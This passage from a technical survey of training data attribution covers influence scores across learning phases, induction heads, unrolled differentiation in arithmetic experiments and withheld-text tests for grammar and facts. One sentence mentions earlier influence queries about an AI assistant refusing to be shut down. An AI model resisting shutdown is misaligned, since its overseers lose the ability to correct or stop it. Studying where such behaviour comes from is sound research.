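Models with low loss are more likely, and $\gamma$ keeps the cloud close to the checkpoint. The weights $\beta_i$ are normally 1. Changing one of them changes both the exponential and the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, so the average behaviour changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[M]}{d\beta_i} = -\big(\mathbb{E}[M L_i]-\mathbb{E}[M]\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]\big) = -\operatorname{Cov}(L_i, M)$$

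If $M$ is the loss on the sparrow, a negative value means the dog helps, in that nearby models that do better on the dog also tend to do better on the sparrow. To estimate the value, one takes many noisy gradient steps around the checkpoint, records both losses at each step and computes their covariance.

If the loss is roughly quadratic near the checkpoint, the parameters in the cloud have covariance $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss, and the score reduces to a damped influence function. The Bayesian version therefore still estimates the effect of reweighting an example, but can do so at any checkpoint.

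### What happens between two phases

Lee and colleagues predict changes of influence from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of models whose loss has no single well-defined minimum. In this theory, a simple solution can be more probable at first, until enough data accumulate for a more complex solution with lower loss to take over. Near the switch, the cloud contains models of both kinds. Call the two phases $U$ and $V$, with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$, and let $\mu$ be the average loss on an example within a phase. Writing each loss as its phase average plus a deviation splits the covariance:

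$$\operatorname{Cov}(L_i,L_j)=\pi_U\operatorname{Cov}_U+\pi_V\operatorname{Cov}_V+\pi_U\pi_V(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U}-\mu_{j,V})$$

The two covariances on the left are the within-phase part, which comes from the deviations. The between-phase part on the right comes from the phase averages, because each average takes only two values, one for each phase.

The product $\pi_U\pi_V$ is nearly zero when one phase dominates and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when the two are equally likely. In an invented example, the covariance within each phase is −0.2, and the switch lowers one loss by 2 and the other by 1. The total covariance is −0.18 when 1% of the cloud is in the new phase, rises to +0.3 at an even split, and then falls back towards −0.2. Extra weight on one example would therefore harm the other at first, help it during the transition and harm it again afterwards. The peak is largest for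 examples whose losses differ most between the phases. The sign can also change if the covariances within the two phases differ.

This explanation doesn't seem to fit the dog and the sparrow. Learning to tell mammals from birds lowers the loss on both, so the between-phase covariance is positive and would make the dog helpful. But Lee and colleagues find the greatest harm at that transition. The harm must come from covariance within a phase, and the overlap of errors explains it without any mixture of phases. The toy experiment is therefore stronger evidence that influence changes with the stage of learning than it is for this theory of why it changes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their Bayesian account and ordinary gradient training is still an open question.

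### Removing the dog for a whole run and for 100 epochs

To check the scores, Lee and colleagues trained the network without the dog for all 10,000 epochs (passes over the data) and compared its loss on the other objects with that of the normal run throughout training. The differences followed a pattern similar to the Bayesian scores. The agreement is partly due to selection, since the published curves use the sampling settings that correlated best with retraining. However, a separate mathematical derivation and damped influence functions showed the same kind of reversal, so the reversal does not depend on those settings.

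They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, starting the gap 200 epochs later in each run. Within each gap they added up the difference in loss from the normal run. The loss on the cat rose most when the gap began around epoch 3,000 and fell most when it began around epoch 6,000. According to the influence scores, the dog was most helpful to the cat at the first of these times and most harmful at the second. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier.

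These short removals show that the same example can have opposite effects at different times. But Lee and colleagues measured the loss during the gap, not at the end of training. Once the dog was back in the training data, the network could probably make up the difference, so the result does not show that the timing of the gap affected the final model.

### Brackets and repeated text in language models

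The language-model experiments began with Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters. Lee and colleagues sorted the tokens of 600 short sequences by their role in the text and computed the average influence between classes at successive checkpoints. At first, opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other. This soon reversed as the model learned to tell them apart. In a finer breakdown, opening and closing brackets of the same type later came to help each other if they were curly, square or angle, but not if they were round.

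Another class was induction patterns, in which a pair of tokens recurs and the model can predict the second token from its earlier occurrence. Influence within this class began to strengthen around step 128, grew for about 30,000 steps, and then weakened. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues had reported a similar rise and fall for the circuit that Pythia models use for this task. The similarity is suggestive, but these curves were produced without retraining.

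Lee and colleagues trained another Pythia-14M and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each test sequence was a series of random tokens followed by the same series again. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences rose sharply as the model formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. The heads started to improve shortly before influence rose, so in this run the rise was not an early sign of the transition.

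The test sequences were not in the training data. Their scores, like those of the invented sentences about Astrobia, describe the effect of introducing them at that checkpoint.

The best causal evidence comes from a transformer with 3 million parameters. In separate runs, Lee and colleagues multiplied the loss on induction tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at different points in training. Without this intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the first 500 steps or between steps 1,000 and 1,500 delayed or prevented them, while extra weight between steps 2,000 and 2,500 had little effect. Extra weight starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form earlier, as early as step 5,000. Unlike the short removals of the dog, the early interventions had effects that lasted well beyond the 500 steps. All the runs used the same initial parameters and order of data,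 which isolates the effect of timing but doesn't show how much that effect varies between initialisations.

### How much remains at the end

An example can affect a model strongly when the model trains on it but very little afterwards. Wang and colleagues measure the effect that remains in the finished model using trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which deletes an example from one training step and repeats the later steps. They tested their approximation of this measure on a small network for handwritten digits by deleting each of 100 examples either from the last epoch or from every epoch. The estimates correlated strongly with the retraining results in both cases, while influence functions correlated only weakly.

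How much of an early effect survives depends on the data that follow. In the approximation, each later example reduces the earlier displacement in the direction of its own gradient. A text about quantum computing therefore loses more of its influence when many similar texts come later than when few do. The model may still know the material, because it may have learned it again from the later texts.

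Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs. They used a training passage about a military video game as the query and looked for the data with the most influence on it. After the first epoch, a related passage about the history of war ranked above the query passage itself, even though the model had already trained on the query passage. The query passage ranked first after the second and third epochs.

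They also show what an ordinary influence function assumes about timing. Suppose we don't know at which of $T$ steps the model trained on an example, so we average the effect over all of them. Suppose also that the model was already in its final state at every step, with a constant Hessian $H$ and learning rate $\eta$. The later steps then form a geometric series:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\eta\,(I-\eta H)^k \approx \frac{1}{T}H^{-1}$$

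On this view, this is where the inverse Hessian in the influence formula comes from. A score at the final checkpoint averages over every time at which the model could have trained on the example, but treats the model at each of those times as if training had already finished. In the toy network, which ends up fitting all eight objects, the final score gives the dog no influence on the sparrow, although the dog had earlier helped the network learn the sparrow and then hindered it. Lee and colleagues point out that these two effects could cancel in a sum over checkpoints such as TracIn's.

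### Texts that speed up an induction head

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) claim to trace the training origins of interpretable units, which are parts of a model whose function researchers understand. They measure an induction head's behaviour by how strongly the head promotes the correct next token in repeated random sequences. They compute influence using only the head's own parameters. Their experiments cover Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters.

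In the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 training samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when the head emerges. They then retrained the model, either ignoring the gradients of the top 100,000 samples or adding extra copies of them at step 900. In the three larger models, scoring began at step 0. Ignoring the selected samples delayed or weakened the head, and adding copies made it emerge earlier, while doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including code, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Control samples matched for repeated word sequences, topic area and other properties had less effect than the selected samples, so the scores reflect more than repetition.

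Chen and colleagues conclude that the final formation of the head depends on the training data collectively, and that the selected samples mainly change how fast it forms. This fits the evidence much better than their claim that the selected samples are necessary for the circuit to develop. The head reached a similar final score with and without the interventions, and it still improved noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples. High-scoring samples from earlier or later steps also worked when substituted into the period when the head emerged.

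The experiments by Chen and colleagues answer the retraining question for large groups of data, with the head's progress during training as the outcome, but they don't answer the origin question. Chen and colleagues also used a language model to turn the patterns in the top samples into programs that generate similar text. Adding this text raised the head's score in the 14-million-parameter model from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the test period. In the 160-million-parameter model, text based on the smallest model's top samples produced a gain of 9.8%, compared with 2.6% for text based on the larger model's own top samples. So data that were never in the original corpus can speed up the head's development, as the supposed origins do.

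The scores also leave out indirect effects. An induction head relies on an earlier head that tracks the previous token, and a sample may help mainly by improving the earlier head. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, so a change in one head doesn't necessarily mean an equal change in the model's overall ability.

More checkpoints would show more precisely when particular data speed up or slow down learning, but each score would still be conditional on the model at that checkpoint. In the toy task, the network could learn to tell mammals from birds without the dog, because the cat, sparrow and penguin remain, but not if both birds were missing from the start. Influence curves for single objects would not by themselves reveal this difference, even with many checkpoints. For induction heads, the corresponding test would be to train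 a model from scratch on text with almost no repetition. It is unclear whether such text would still resemble language, because ordinary prose repeats names and phrases so often.

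## An arithmetic skill followed before, during and after it appears

Researchers can withhold a kind of data from a whole training run much more easily when they generate that data themselves. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with arithmetic problems they had generated. They knew exactly which data contained the arithmetic, so they could score the data while the skill was developing and then check the scores by retraining.

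### The skill and its training data

Each problem gives a starting number and one or two operations. The test consists of 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying, such as starting from 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The training data contain five other orders, including subtracting and then multiplying, but not this one, so the test problems differ only slightly from the training problems.

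Half of the training tokens were web text. The other half was split equally among four families, which differ in how they present a problem such as $17\times2+6$.

| Family | Form |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | The problem, the result of each step and the answer, in the same layout as the test |
| Primitive facts | Separate sums with unrelated starting numbers, such as 88 × 2 = 176 and 412 + 6 = 418 |
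| Verbal procedures | Short instructions in English, with the result of each step |
| Code traces | Lines of code that update a variable |

The main model, with 152 million parameters, solved all 200 problems from a third of the way through training onward. Models trained only on web text solved none, so at the coarsest level the origin question is answered: the skill does not appear without the arithmetic data. The skill is also narrow. The arithmetic-trained models solved up to 99% of benchmark problems written as formulas or in the verbal layout, but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

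### Differentiating back through the steps that training took

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced the method that produced the scores. It carries out unrolled differentiation exactly, where SOURCE averages over segments of the run. Let $s_t$ be the state of training at step $t$, meaning the parameters together with the running averages that the optimiser keeps. Each step computes $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,w)$, where $w$ lists the weights of the training examples. MAGIC starts from the gradient of the behaviour measure at the end of training, $\Delta_T=\nabla M(s_T)$, and works backwards:

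$$\Delta_t=\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1},\qquad \mathcal{I}(z)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial w_z}\Big)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

The vector $\Delta_t$ measures how much the final behaviour would change if the state at step $t$ changed slightly. Each term of the sum is the effect of $z$ at one step, including how later steps changed that effect.

For example, suppose a single parameter starts at 0 and takes one step towards 2 and then one towards 6, each covering half the distance. It moves to 1 and then to 3.5. The 6 gets a score of 2.5, the length of the last step. The 2 moved the parameter by 1, but the second step halved that displacement, so its score is 0.5. Retraining without just one of the numbers lowers the result by exactly that number's score. Removing both lowers it by 3.5, but the scores add up to only 3.

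In larger models the scores are exact derivatives, but the prediction for removing an example is still a linear extrapolation. It also applies to one particular run, with fixed initial parameters and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and measured the LDS. It was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the instruction tuning of Gemma-2B, an open language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. Each behaviour requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training.

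Their language-model experiments began with pretrained models, so pretraining text received no score. Even when training from scratch, they sometimes had to train for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation, because the result of early training can depend too erratically on the data weights. They point out that data from those first steps then receives no score.

### Where the scores predict retraining

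Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues ran MAGIC with the open-source library Bergson (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, *Bergson*, 2026). They first tried to score a full 30,518-step run of an 86-million-parameter model. The vector $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards. At 0.5% per step, a quantity grows by a factor of $10^{38}$, about the largest number ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, in about 17,500 steps. The calculation gave no finite score for 44.7% of the 512-token training blocks.

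Limiting the size of $\Delta_t$ made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Each figure comes from 12 retraining runs, too few to distinguish it from zero or to rule out a moderate correlation. The limit also distorts the scores, since shrinking $\Delta_t$ at one step shrinks the contributions of all earlier steps. These figures therefore don't show how well the exact derivative would have done.

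Shorter calculations suggest that it would have failed too. When the 86-million-parameter model trained on 256 blocks per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps to 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found the same tendency in related methods. Linearisation error builds up with each later step and grows with the learning rate. For a small digit classifier, the correlation with retraining fell from 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.21 at 0.001.

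A second source of error, which can be even larger, is assuming the wrong optimiser. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.73 in one setting. MAGIC avoids this error because it differentiates the optimiser's actual steps, but Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

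The main results of *MathaMAGICal* come from windows of 100 training steps. Each window continues training from a saved checkpoint of the 152-million-parameter model, using 25,600 blocks the model hasn't seen. The researchers repeated each window 48 times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the blocks.

| Window | Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
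| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 | 0.99 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 | 0.99 |

The predictions are excellent, but the effects are very small. Removing 1% of the blocks typically changed the loss on the test answers by about 0.1% in the first window and 1% in the last. The behaviour measure is this loss, not the number of problems solved, which changed by only a few within a window. The scores therefore account for small improvements in the probabilities of the right digits, while most of the rise in accuracy happened outside the windows.

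Gradient similarity at the starting checkpoint failed the same retraining test. Its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.10 in four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 in two windows of the larger model. Its rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so inspecting them would not have revealed the failure. It was the only rival method in the comparison; SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit while still processing its first segment.

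### Single blocks and whole families

To measure what each family contributes as a whole, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues resumed training from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing. They trained for eight passes over the data, leaving out either an entire arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text, which in either case is 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks. The table compares the results, averaged over three runs, with the scores from the window that starts at the same checkpoint. A lift of 2 means a family supplied twice its share of the most helpful, or most harmful, 5% of blocks.

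| Left out | Lift, most helpful | Lift, most harmful | Problems solved after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 of 200 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Some of the web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples supplied many of the most helpful blocks and nearly as many of the most harmful ones. Their average score was close to zero, and its sign changed between windows. Adding up the scores would have given little indication that the model solves nothing without worked examples. One reason is that worked examples are redundant, like near-copies of a document, so removing a single block leaves thousands of others. Another is that the deletion experiment ran for much longer than the 100 steps over which the scores are accurate.

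The drop to zero partly reflects the test's layout. Only the worked examples share that layout, so a model trained without them might still be able to calculate but fail to set out its answer in the required form. The model solved 17 problems at the checkpoint and none after retraining without the worked examples, which fits this explanation. Giving the retrained model the same problems in the verbal layout would help show whether it can still calculate. The result for primitive facts is better evidence about arithmetic, because they share neither the test's layout nor its chains of operations, yet the model still solved 22 fewer problems when they were removed than after random removal.

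The experiment also leaves the first 2,114 steps unchanged, and code traces may have taught the model something in those steps that it no longer needed them for afterwards. Removing web text may have helped simply because it raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

The four arithmetic families rank in the same order by how much deleting them hurt the model as by helpful lift. With only four families, that would happen by chance one time in 24. The lifts also depend on the stage of training. Worked examples had their highest helpful lift, 2.83, before the skill appeared, and primitive facts had theirs, 2.40, while it was forming. Once the skill was present, all the lifts moved towards 1.

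### Code or web text before the arithmetic

The most informative experiment for the origin question changes the pretraining data while keeping the later training data the same. One 86-million-parameter model was pretrained on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic problems in either corpus. After pretraining, neither model solved any of the 200 test problems. Both were then trained for 800 steps on the same arithmetic data, after which the code model solved 130 problems and the web-text model solved 26.

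The scores within the arithmetic phase were accurate for both models, with LDS values of 0.995 and 0.996. In both, worked examples were heavily over-represented among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. These results do not explain why one model had learned five times as many problems as the other. That difference came from pretraining, and MAGIC could not score the pretraining documents because they were not used in the steps it differentiated. Whatever pretraining supplied is part of the reference, as it was for the two-parameter model scored after pretraining.

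Pretraining on code made the largest difference to this skill, but deleting the code traces from the arithmetic phase did no more harm than deleting random blocks. Someone who looked only at that phase could reasonably conclude that code is unimportant for the skill.

Code pretraining seems to have helped the model learn arithmetic faster. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues returned to checkpoints before the rise in accuracy and continued training for 600 steps with random blocks removed. The two models then solved about 160 and 130 problems, so the gap shrank from 104 to 31. A 152-million-parameter model pretrained on web text solved 141 after its own 800-step arithmetic phase, so code was not required. Models that had seen no arithmetic got at most 2% right in any of seven prompt formats, which shows that the arithmetic phase taught the skill.

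The figures of 130 and 26 each come from a single model, and accuracy can rise steeply once learning starts, so a modest difference in timing could look very large at step 800. The comparison is also only between code and web text. No model began the arithmetic phase from random parameters, so we can't tell whether code helped, web text hindered, or both helped to different degrees. *Nothing from Something* (2026), on whether language models can discover zero, reports that pretraining on language can speed up the learning of new mathematical concepts, which makes it plausible that web text helped too. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes earlier evidence that code improves abilities outside programming, such as keeping track of entities in a text.

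Even if the numerical problems could be solved, a derivative through both stages would estimate only the effects of small changes within one corpus. Replacing web text with code is a much larger change, and the direct way to measure its effect is to train both models.

### One run or the training recipe

Even within the arithmetic phase, a block's score applies to only one run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed in batch size, optimiser or damping, and the rank correlations between the windows' scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Scores from runs with different random seeds agreed no better. A block can be among the most helpful in one run and among the most harmful in another, and both scores can be correct. But the families' shares of the extreme scores stayed much the same.

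This raises the question of what a claim about a single example's role refers to. It could be about the model that someone actually trained, or about the training recipe, meaning the data and procedure with the random choices left open. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two with a standard decomposition. If $M$ is the behaviour of a model from a random run and $\hat M$ is a prediction based on the dataset alone, then

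$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat M-M)^2\big]=\big(\hat M-\mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(M)$$

Knowing more about the data cannot reduce the second term, because it comes from the initial parameters and the order of the examples. MAGIC holds both fixed, so the term is zero and the scores apply only to that run. Averaging the scores over many seeds would give an answer about the training recipe.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without that example in the training data. There are several ways to measure that difference. In a small regression task, removing one point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made the predictions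 vary much more between runs. Averaging over runs would miss most of the second point's effect.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining can reflect random variation between runs rather than a bad method.

A rough calculation shows how many runs a claim about the recipe would need in the arithmetic experiments. Suppose a block's score is the sum of a part common to all runs and an independent part specific to each. A correlation of 0.05 between runs then means that the common part accounts for 5% of the variance in scores. Averaging each block's score over 19 runs would raise that share to half.

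Other settings are less extreme. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models pretrained on synthetic tables, influence scores for single training tasks had an agreement of 0.85 across seeds and checkpoints. Agreement was 0.91 after the tasks were grouped by the process that generated them. *f-INE* (2025) builds training randomness into its definition of influence, and its scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, an older gradient-based method.

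For the arithmetic skill, I think the evidence supports origin claims about families, but supports them about single blocks only as part of one model's history. A worked example may have helped a particular model learn the skill, but another run with the same data could have learned it without that example's help. The conclusion could be different for a fact that only one document states.

### From rankings to properties of data

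Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of how developers should use attribution in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*. (Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl co-wrote both this position paper and *MathaMAGICal*.) They argue that a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, whereas a property that explains why some documents helped can be tested on new data and in new models. They call the study of how abilities depend on data and training conditions "capability provenance", and distinguish five questions that need different evidence. The last column of the table applies these questions to the arithmetic experiments.

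| Question | Evidence it needs | Arithmetic experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Scores for a stated behaviour and counterfactual | Accurate scores within short windows |
| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the data and of rival explanations | Worked steps or the test's layout, not yet separated |
| Does the relationship predict new outcomes? | Predictions checked on separate evidence | Family patterns recur across runs, but only for one skill |
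| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison, including side effects | Deletion experiments with up to three seeds |
| How do the data shape the computation? | A tested account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Not studied |

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Matlin and colleagues illustrate this with a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence scores to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Many of those scores came from common function words or isolated tokens in otherwise harmless text. Suppressing selected tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The original scores reflected real influence, but whole documents were the wrong unit to remove.

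The position paper reports no new experiments, but it states what would refute its position. Selection rules derived from attribution would have to outperform rules that take less computation, such as classifiers that rate text quality, on a corpus that wasn't used to find the attribution-based rules. The comparison must also count the computation used for attribution. The arithmetic experiments don't test whether attribution meets this demanding standard.

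The code pretraining result would suit such a test. Code may help because it gives a model practice in updating a variable and using the new value in the next line. If so, adding text with that property to a web corpus should shorten the arithmetic phase, and adding code without it should help less.

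## Facts and grammar rules whose source is known because it was withheld

To withhold a fact or a grammar rule from ordinary text, researchers first have to find every sentence that contains it, which isn't necessary for arithmetic they generated themselves. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues found and removed such sentences for four rules of English and several hundred facts, then checked whether influence scores pick out the removed sentences.

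For each property, they split the corpus into sentences that have it and sentences that don't. They trained one model on the whole corpus and a second, from the same initial parameters, only on the sentences without the property. They kept the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, computed influence scores for those items using the first model, and looked at the ten sentences with the highest scores.

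Withholding answers the origin question for the removed sentences as a group. The second model trains without them from the first step, so it can't have learned the property from them or from near-copies. It also misses whatever they would have helped it learn from later text. The influence scores are computed from the finished first model and answer the reweighting question. If the removed sentences get the highest scores, the two questions have the same answer for that property.

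The design assumes that a filter can find all the sentences with the property, and that the model learns the property from those sentences rather than from combinations of other text. Sindlinger and colleagues call the second assumption an idealisation. Even if both assumptions hold, the comparison shows only that the model needed the removed sentences. They may not have been enough on their own, just as pretraining was not enough for the two-parameter model, which also needed fine-tuning.

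### What the second model failed to learn

The grammar tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they follow a rule, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The first rule limits which quantifiers can follow "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"). The second requires reflexive pronouns to match their subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"). The third keeps a question word next to its noun ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"). The fourth covers negative polarity items, which are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore").

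The facts come from BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact, the model ranks 5 to 60 possible answers, and Sindlinger and colleagues count the fact as learned only if the right answer comes first in all three wordings of the question.

They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and permissively licensed text. Models trained on up to 1.3 billion tokens have about 125 million parameters, and those trained on more have 356 million. Common Corpus supports few of the facts, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two names occur together in at least ten sentences, which left 601 facts for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For each fact that the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing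 both names. If either name had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences containing only that name.

The table gives the results for the largest models. The last two columns show how many items only one of the two models got right.

| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, text withheld | Only the full model right | Only the second model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
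| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
| Question-word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

The last column indicates the amount of noise. The filter covered only facts the full model had learned, so it did not target the text behind the 158 Wikipedia facts that only the second model knew. The second model may have gained some of these facts because it saw the data in a different order, and others because a competing answer was removed. For example, with "Warsaw" removed, the model can answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. If chance gains and chance losses are about equally common, up to 60% of the 261 losses could be due to chance, and those losses are no evidence of where a fact came from. This problem hardly affects the first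 two grammar rules. Because each comparison used a single random seed, the results don't show which individual losses were due to chance.

The second model also got right 398 of the 659 Wikipedia facts that the full model got right. Its training data contained almost no sentences with both names, so it must have inferred these answers from other text or given them because they are common for that type of question.

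The grammar filters miss some of the sentences they are meant to remove. In a hand-checked sample, the filter found 78% of the sentences with quantifiers after "there" and 62% of those with the question-word order. For reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items, Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by removing every sentence that contained one of the words. But a model trained without "himself" lacks the word as well as the rule, so the experiment can't separate the source of the rule from the source of the word.

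### How often the scores recover the withheld text

To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by a difference of two scores. If $s^+$ is the acceptable sentence, $s^-$ the unacceptable one, and $\mathcal{I}(z,s)$ the influence of $z$ on the probability of $s$, the contrast is

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-)$$

The subtraction cancels any effect on both sentences alike, a step missing from the queries about the assistant's refusal to be shut down.

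They compared three scores, each a cosine between compressed gradients. One was gradient similarity and another was K-FAC, a slightly simpler version of EK-FAC. The third was TrackStar, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar transforms each gradient before taking the cosine:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

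Dividing by $\sqrt V$, the typical size of each parameter's gradient, stops a few parameters from dominating the score (Sindlinger and colleagues left this step out). The random projection $P$ compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. The matrix $R$ replaces the Hessian and is estimated from products of compressed gradients, some from the training text and some from the test questions. Gradient directions common to all the questions, such as those produced by their shared wording, therefore count for less.

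The baseline was BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model. The table shows what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the withheld text, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
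| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question-word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

TrackStar did best on facts, but no method exceeded 35% on Common Corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 roughly matched the best score on question-word order but did worse on most other properties. It recovered withheld text 100% of the time for reflexive pronouns, but this is less impressive because the filter had removed sentences by matching the same few words that BM25 matches.

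The figures for facts are still well above chance, since sentences with both names are rare. But the search was easier than it would be in practice. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues added all the withheld sentences to a fixed sample of 5 million others, which made the withheld sentences nearly 40 times as common among the candidates as in the Wikipedia corpus.

Using the acceptable sentence alone, without the contrast, gave similar rankings for quantifiers, question-word order and facts, but recovered much less of the withheld text for negative polarity items and reflexive pronouns. An investigator who wants to know why a model chose one word therefore has to decide which alternative to compare it with.

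### What ranked high instead

Most of the other high-ranking sentences in the grammar tests were related to the rule. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" can support "The boy hurt himself", since it also links a pronoun to its subject. Sentences with a negation but no polarity item ranked high in the polarity tests.

When the ranking recovered withheld text, it mostly recovered sentences that shared words with the test item. With K-FAC, 96% of the recovered reflexive sentences contained the same pronoun as the query. For negative polarity items, 79% of the recovered sentences contained the same item as the query. Most of the rest contained a different polarity item, and these are better evidence that the ranking responds to the rule itself.

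For Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names and 19% contained both. Some of the sentences with one name had also been withheld, because the filter removed sentences with a single rare name. Sindlinger and colleagues counted only sentences with both names as recovered, so the 26% understates how much withheld text the scores found. Other high-ranking sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute the fragments' high ranking to the cosine, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

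### Text that states a fact and text that changes the answer

Chang and colleagues had already found that the texts that most influence a factual answer often don't state the fact. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages, and searched the whole corpus for texts that influenced the models' answers about 5,415 facts. Each query was a prompt with its answer, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

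They used another language model to judge whether any of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact. They also took one training step on a retrieved passage, starting from the finished model, and recorded the change in the answer's probability. They call this a tail-patch.

| Ranking method | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Average tail-patch change |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
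| Gecko, a text-similarity model | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. In a separate search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences already known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar ranked highest. The dot product failed both tests because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients.

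The tail-patch is a real training step, so errors in the score can't explain this difference. But the difference doesn't show where the model learned the fact, because a passage that taught the fact may have little left to add, as with the copies of Tolstoy's sentence. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the share of passages that state the fact drops for facts that C4 mentions more than 10,000 times. In their example, the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but the top passage was about an Amsterdam orchestra. The model had probably learned early that Munich is in Germany, which left only a small gradient at the end of training.

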